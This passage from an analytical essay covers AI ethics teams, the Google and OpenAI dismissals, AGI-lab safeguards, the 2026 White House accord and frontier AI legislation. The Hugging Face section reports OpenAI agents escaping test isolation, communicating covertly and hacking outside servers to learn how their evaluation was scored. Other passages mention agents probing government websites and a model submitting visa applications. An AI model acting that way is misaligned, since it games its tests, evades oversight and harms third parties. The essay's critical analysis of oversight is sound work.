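Critics argue that if any internal team could hold its employer to account, it was Google's, which had prominent leaders, a sympathetic manager and a record of changing products. When the team criticised a technology on which Google's revenue depended, Google tried to stop the criticism and removed the team's leaders. They expect teams at other companies to fail in the same way because those companies have the same incentives. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher whom Gebru had helped to enter the field, told Simonite that "the true accountability needs to come from the outside". Whittaker thought Google had told anyone doing critical research that the company would not tolerate such work.

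This version of the argument depends on Google having acted because of the criticism. An employee who knew the review process gave some support for this, saying that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. But other explanations fit too. Some at Google suspected a turf war with ethics teams closer to the product groups, and others thought that managers had lost patience with Gebru. One academic who read the paper called it "middle of the road", which would make it an odd paper to suppress unless Google tolerated very little criticism.

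Another version of the argument does not depend on Google's motives. By Google's own account, its managers set the bar for publication, decided that the paper fell below it, withheld the names of the people who had judged it, and chose when Gebru would leave. Even if Dean was right about every missing citation and Mitchell broke every rule Google says she broke, a better paper by a more obedient researcher would still have gone before the same managers, with the same powers and no duty to explain themselves. Google's review of the paper also lacked the transparent procedures and independent oversight that Wagner requires.

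The structural claim therefore does not depend on the claim about motive, but it also proves less. Nearly every employer can block an employee's work and end her job, and it was clear before 2020 that Google could. By itself, the claim shows that an ethics team cannot bind its company, but not how often the team will persuade it. Concluding that such teams fail when their findings threaten revenue requires a further premise about how managers use their power in those cases.

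The dismissals are poor evidence for that premise because Gebru and Mitchell had many other disputes with their managers. The Reuters report is better evidence because it compares drafts with published versions and quotes the instructions issued between the two. Its findings don't depend on anyone's temper or on what a script was doing in an email account.

The dismissals show that a researcher's fame and a company's fear of bad publicity offer little protection. Mitchell had appealed to Google's concern for its reputation by telling executives that publishing the paper would strengthen the case that the company could police itself. Google went ahead with the dismissals and endured the petition, the resignations, a critical letter from nine Democrats in Congress and the loss of its sponsorship of the conference that had accepted the paper. In May 2021 Dean conceded a "reputational hit". At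 its developer conference that month, Google announced a larger role for language models in search.

### Objections

The dismissals happened at one company, and Gebru's own career supplies a counterexample. In 2018, while she worked at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini published a study showing that Microsoft's software for detecting a person's gender from a photograph was highly inaccurate for Black women. A product manager questioned her about it, but she faced no other consequences, and her laboratory even promoted a newspaper article on the study. So companies do not always punish internal critics. But according to Simonite, Microsoft kept its research division relatively isolated from the business to give researchers freedom, and this too was management's choice. The example is therefore consistent with the structural claim that internal critics' freedom depends on management, but it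 contradicts the prediction that every such team will fail.

People who judge companies' power to suppress research from the cases that became scandals will tend to underestimate it. Gebru's paper was published, and Google's intervention made it far more famous than a literature review would normally become, which suggests that companies are not very good at suppressing research. But the paper had a co-author with tenure at a university, whom Google could not dismiss, and it became a public case only because Gebru refused to comply. The paper on recommendation systems was changed as Google asked, and readers would not have known if someone had not shown the correspondence to Reuters.

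A third objection comes from *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru*, published by Brookings, a think tank that lists Google and Facebook among its donors. It points out that outsiders often lack the data to study a company's systems. Researchers studying whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards extremism can't see users' browsing histories or whether users follow the recommendations, and they can't test the effect of changing the algorithm. When they publish anyway, companies criticise their methods without mentioning that only the company could supply better data. Ethics staff inside a company are sometimes the only people who can check its systems. Brookings also mentions that Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool because it could not remove the tool's bias against women.

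Ethics teams are useful if only insiders can see a problem, but relying on them is risky because managers can edit what they publish and nobody else can correct the record. Gebru accepts the value of insiders. She told MIT Technology Review that the lesson was to keep ethics research inside companies and add more independent research, outside oversight, and protection for employees and whistleblowers. She feared that without these, such teams would do what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work.

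### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Companies can also give outsiders some of an insider's access. OpenAI did this after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and another research group examine its internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

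News of the dismissals broke on 1 October, and OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons each of them says OpenAI gave. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and told him so verbally, without details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI said he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

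In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny any misconduct. They say that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before he shared anything. Wang had permission to read the executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's latest model to the press.

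OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with METR. It also said it agreed with their recommendations, which were to give outside auditors a place inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and keep its researchers' discussions with outside experts open.

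Mitchell's dismissal is the closest parallel at Google to the OpenAI case. In both, the company accused safety or ethics staff of mishandling information, investigated the matter itself and published its conclusion without the evidence. The staff called the accusation a pretext, or at least suggested another reason. Gebru's case is also similar, because at both companies people whose job was to examine risks did not know which rules applied to them. Gebru wanted to know how Google reviewed research, and the OpenAI letter contains a request for clear rules on how employees may work with outsiders.

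The OpenAI dismissals differ considerably from Google's, though. No one has alleged that OpenAI tried to stop a publication. METR's report was already out, so a wish to suppress it cannot explain the dismissals, although a wish to discourage the next one might. The OpenAI researchers did not complain of discrimination. Anyone can read "Stochastic Parrots" and judge Google's claim that it was substandard, but the material that OpenAI says its staff mishandled is secret, so outsiders have less evidence than they had in 2020.

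The OpenAI case also involves outside evaluation, a safeguard that Google's team never had. Gebru proposed outside oversight as a remedy for the weakness of insiders, and Korbak's job was to make a voluntary form of it work. Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what the records mean and where to look. If those employees fear for their jobs, the evaluators may learn less even if they keep their formal access. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators, and one could test that in a year or so by checking whether METR's access has shrunk and whether staff still speak to it freely.

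The motive will be harder to establish, at both OpenAI and Google. People who raise concerns sometimes also break rules, and companies may dismiss them for breaking the rules rather than for their concerns. A company with a good reason for a dismissal may still stay silent to protect other employees' privacy. The most useful evidence would be how the companies treated staff who broke the same rules but had criticised nothing, though only the companies have records of this. If Google usually gave a warning for copying files, or if other OpenAI employees kept their jobs after similar conversations with outsiders, the charge of retaliation would be much stronger.

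## How these critics judge the safeguards of AGI labs

AGI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that say they aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. These three are the best known. Their safeguards look more like a bank's risk management than Google's 2019 advisory council, and defenders of these safeguards mostly worry about catastrophes rather than biased software.

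Much of the case for these safeguards comes from Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 he and his colleagues asked experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, including a board risk committee, an internal audit team and an emergency plan. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every practice. Whittaker would presumably ask how many of them relied on the labs for work or access. In a paper on internal audit, Schuett argues that AI companies don't seem to follow the best practices of other industries and should adopt them instead of inventing their own. He calls this an obvious first step but says it may not be enough.

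### Who controls each safeguard

A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's risks. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which no ethics team can do, so a committee that learns of problems early could stop a dangerous launch. But much depends on who appoints the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors revolted, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. This objection extends Bietti's point about ethics staff to directors.

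An internal audit team works inside the company but separately from its product teams. It checks whether controls work and reports to the board. For example, if a lab promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the safety team runs the test, and the internal auditors check that the team tested the version the lab released. Schuett thinks auditors would also give directors a more accurate picture of risk and give whistleblowers someone to contact.

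Gebru and Mitchell have worked on internal audits themselves, co-writing a framework for auditing algorithms with Inioluwa Deborah Raji in 2020. They warned in it that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, which makes independence difficult. Schuett also lists capture by senior management among the limits of internal audit. Both sides recognise this weakness, but they disagree about how much an internal check is worth without an outside one.

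An emergency plan sets out who can switch a system off or restrict access to it, and whom they must tell. Deciding this in advance is useful because people under commercial pressure tend to decide badly in a crisis. Companies do sometimes stop. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. But the company decides what counts as an emergency and when it is over, and unless a law requires disclosure, it also decides whether outsiders hear of it. This objection follows from Wagner's point that voluntary commitments give injured people no recourse, though he wrote before AGI labs had such plans.

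Critics have attacked published safety frameworks more directly. These documents describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a 2025 paper, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute compare the frameworks with risk analysis for nuclear systems, which uses thresholds that society has accepted. They argue that AI companies have set their own thresholds and replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, a practice they call "safety revisionism".

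Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if others show none, but it makes the rule weakest under intense competition. Schuett and two colleagues proposed in 2024 that outsiders grade these frameworks. A bad grade carries no penalty, but publication makes it harder for a company to weaken its promises quietly.

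### What the critics say now

In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview given on 1 October 2026 (Goodman, 2026), Gebru says executives such as Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She says they lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She thinks claims that AI threatens human existence are overblown, and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture".

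Some evidence supports the claims about marketing and capture. Two days before the interview, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which helps the companies' marketing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation shows an attempt to gain influence, but not what it achieved.

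I find the part about liability less convincing. A company that warns that its product could kill people makes it easier for a victim to argue that the harm was foreseeable. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus contained a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That wording may protect Anthropic from shareholders who later claim they weren't told of the risks, but an injured stranger could use it against the company in a lawsuit. Executives who only wanted to avoid liability would do better to call their products ordinary software. Gebru's argument is stronger if talk of extinction leads legislators to write new rules that displace existing liability, and one can check whether a particular bill does this.

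The other critics differ from her in emphasis. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* is closest to her view, since it treats AGI as a mythology that companies use to shut down arguments about cost and power. Whittaker, speaking at a conference in March 2025, raised an objection that doesn't depend on AGI ever being built. She said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, need access to your browser, credit card, calendar and messages just to book a concert and tell your friends. She considers that access a serious threat to security and privacy.

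Mitchell shares more of the concerns of people in the labs who worry about AGI, but not the labs' ambition to build it. In February 2025, when she worked at Hugging Face, she and three colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people, including risks to human life, grow as users give up control. That same month, she also co-wrote a paper urging researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal.

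Some people who believe in extinction risk also distrust self-governance. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They concluded that government, not the companies, must set binding standards and require independent audits. Gebru rejects their premise but shares much of their conclusion, so the disagreement affects what to regulate first more than whether to regulate.

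### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive attended, but the company is not a signatory.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to establish:

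1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether models hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

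The accord is close to a one-page version of Schuett's programme, without the emergency plan. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Against Wagner's six criteria, the accord does poorly:

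| Criterion | What the accord provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside participation | Only executives and the president signed; the companies meet among themselves to update standards | Fails |
| External oversight | An independent auditor or evaluator, which the company hires | Partly met |
| Transparent decisions | No duty in the four layers to publish findings or reasons | Fails |
| Stable, justified standards | Named areas of risk, but no thresholds | Mostly fails |
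| No substitution for rights | Nothing on rights in the four layers | Fails |
| Relation to law | A remark that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later | Mostly fails |

The accord still provides better oversight than Google's council, which could not inspect anything, and Wagner's criteria allow the audits to be confidential. But the company pays the auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they answer to regulators and investors can sue them, whereas auditors under the accord report to a committee of their client's directors. Another weakness is that the accord covers chemical weapons but not discrimination, which was the main subject of Gebru and Mitchell's work at Google.

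Reactions to the accord are better evidence that promises are taking the place of law than anything in Wagner's chapter. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", though Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The administration was open about preferring promises to law, whereas Wagner had to infer the European Commission's preference from its wording.

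### Attempts to make it stick

In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must report and fix such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

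On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make it possible to tell when a company has broken its word, which is real progress. But the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes. The companies also write the minimum standards.

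But "voluntary" may understate the pressure on them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of the release of powerful models through what amounts to a licensing system, without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. In August the White House had declined to publish its framework for vetting new models. Only a select group of companies would see it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

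If the think tank is right, the companies are more constrained than the theory of ethics washing predicts. But this still isn't the kind of regulation critics want, because citizens can't invoke a secret standard or tell whether officials apply it evenly. A secret standard would also fail Wagner's demand for transparency at least as badly as a corporate ethics board does.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

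The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face counts against both the labs and some of their critics. METR reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

OpenAI already had a published safety framework and a board committee on safety, but neither stopped its models from hacking outside systems. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Basu summarises, its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If so, the problem was that people with the power to act on the warnings did not do so, as critics of self-governance have long predicted. An external auditor might have repeated the warnings, but under the accord it would have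 given them to the same company's directors.

The incident also makes it hard to dismiss warnings about powerful AI as marketing. The detailed account comes from METR, not from OpenAI's marketing, and the incident embarrassed OpenAI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Gebru could reply that a system that breaks into another company to find out how its test works is what she means by a faulty product. She would be right about responsibility. People can think OpenAI should answer for the damage without believing in superintelligence, and California's lawsuit shows that it is possible to try to hold an AI company liable without waiting for a new AI statute. But "faulty" and "unreliable" suggest software that can't do much, and these agents were dangerous because they were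 competent. The break-in was far less serious than human extinction, but it shows that losing control of AI agents is already a problem, so critics who treat the subject as a distraction are mistaken.

Mitchell's position holds up best. Seventeen months earlier, she had warned about giving agents autonomy while she was working at the company that agents would later attack. Whittaker's concern about what agents can access also holds up well, although her example was a personal assistant with too many permissions, whereas METR described agents that got around their limits.

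### Can voluntary practice become law?

Critics charge that safeguards replace regulation, but defenders reasonably reply that companies can try out a practice before legislators make it compulsory. For example, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

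New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws change the answers to some of the critics' questions. A Californian company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any significant change and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can also sue it for breaking the version in force. Legislators had more to copy because voluntary frameworks already existed.

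Critics answer that companies then end up writing their own rules. SB 53 gives them some support, since it lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company set the thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only under further conditions, so it is not clear that OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

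Companies are also trying to shape federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which lists the White House's voluntary commitments among the building blocks for a national system. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it came out the same week Altman met congressional leaders. A company that helps define the voluntary practice and then offers it to Congress as the starting point has a large advantage over people who had no part in defining it, even if there is nothing sinister about proposing legislation and some of its proposals may be good.

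The bills before Congress in December 2026 suggest that this advantage has limits. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

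The critics' argument applies best to the FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify models. The MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The argument applies least to the SAFE AI Act, under which the government would set the standards, place its own evaluators inside companies and be able to limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Gebru charges that companies use talk of superintelligence to escape liability, but this bill takes the danger of runaway AI more seriously than the others and would increase companies' liability.

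None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, federal policy would still rest largely on the accord, under which the companies write the standards and choose the auditors.
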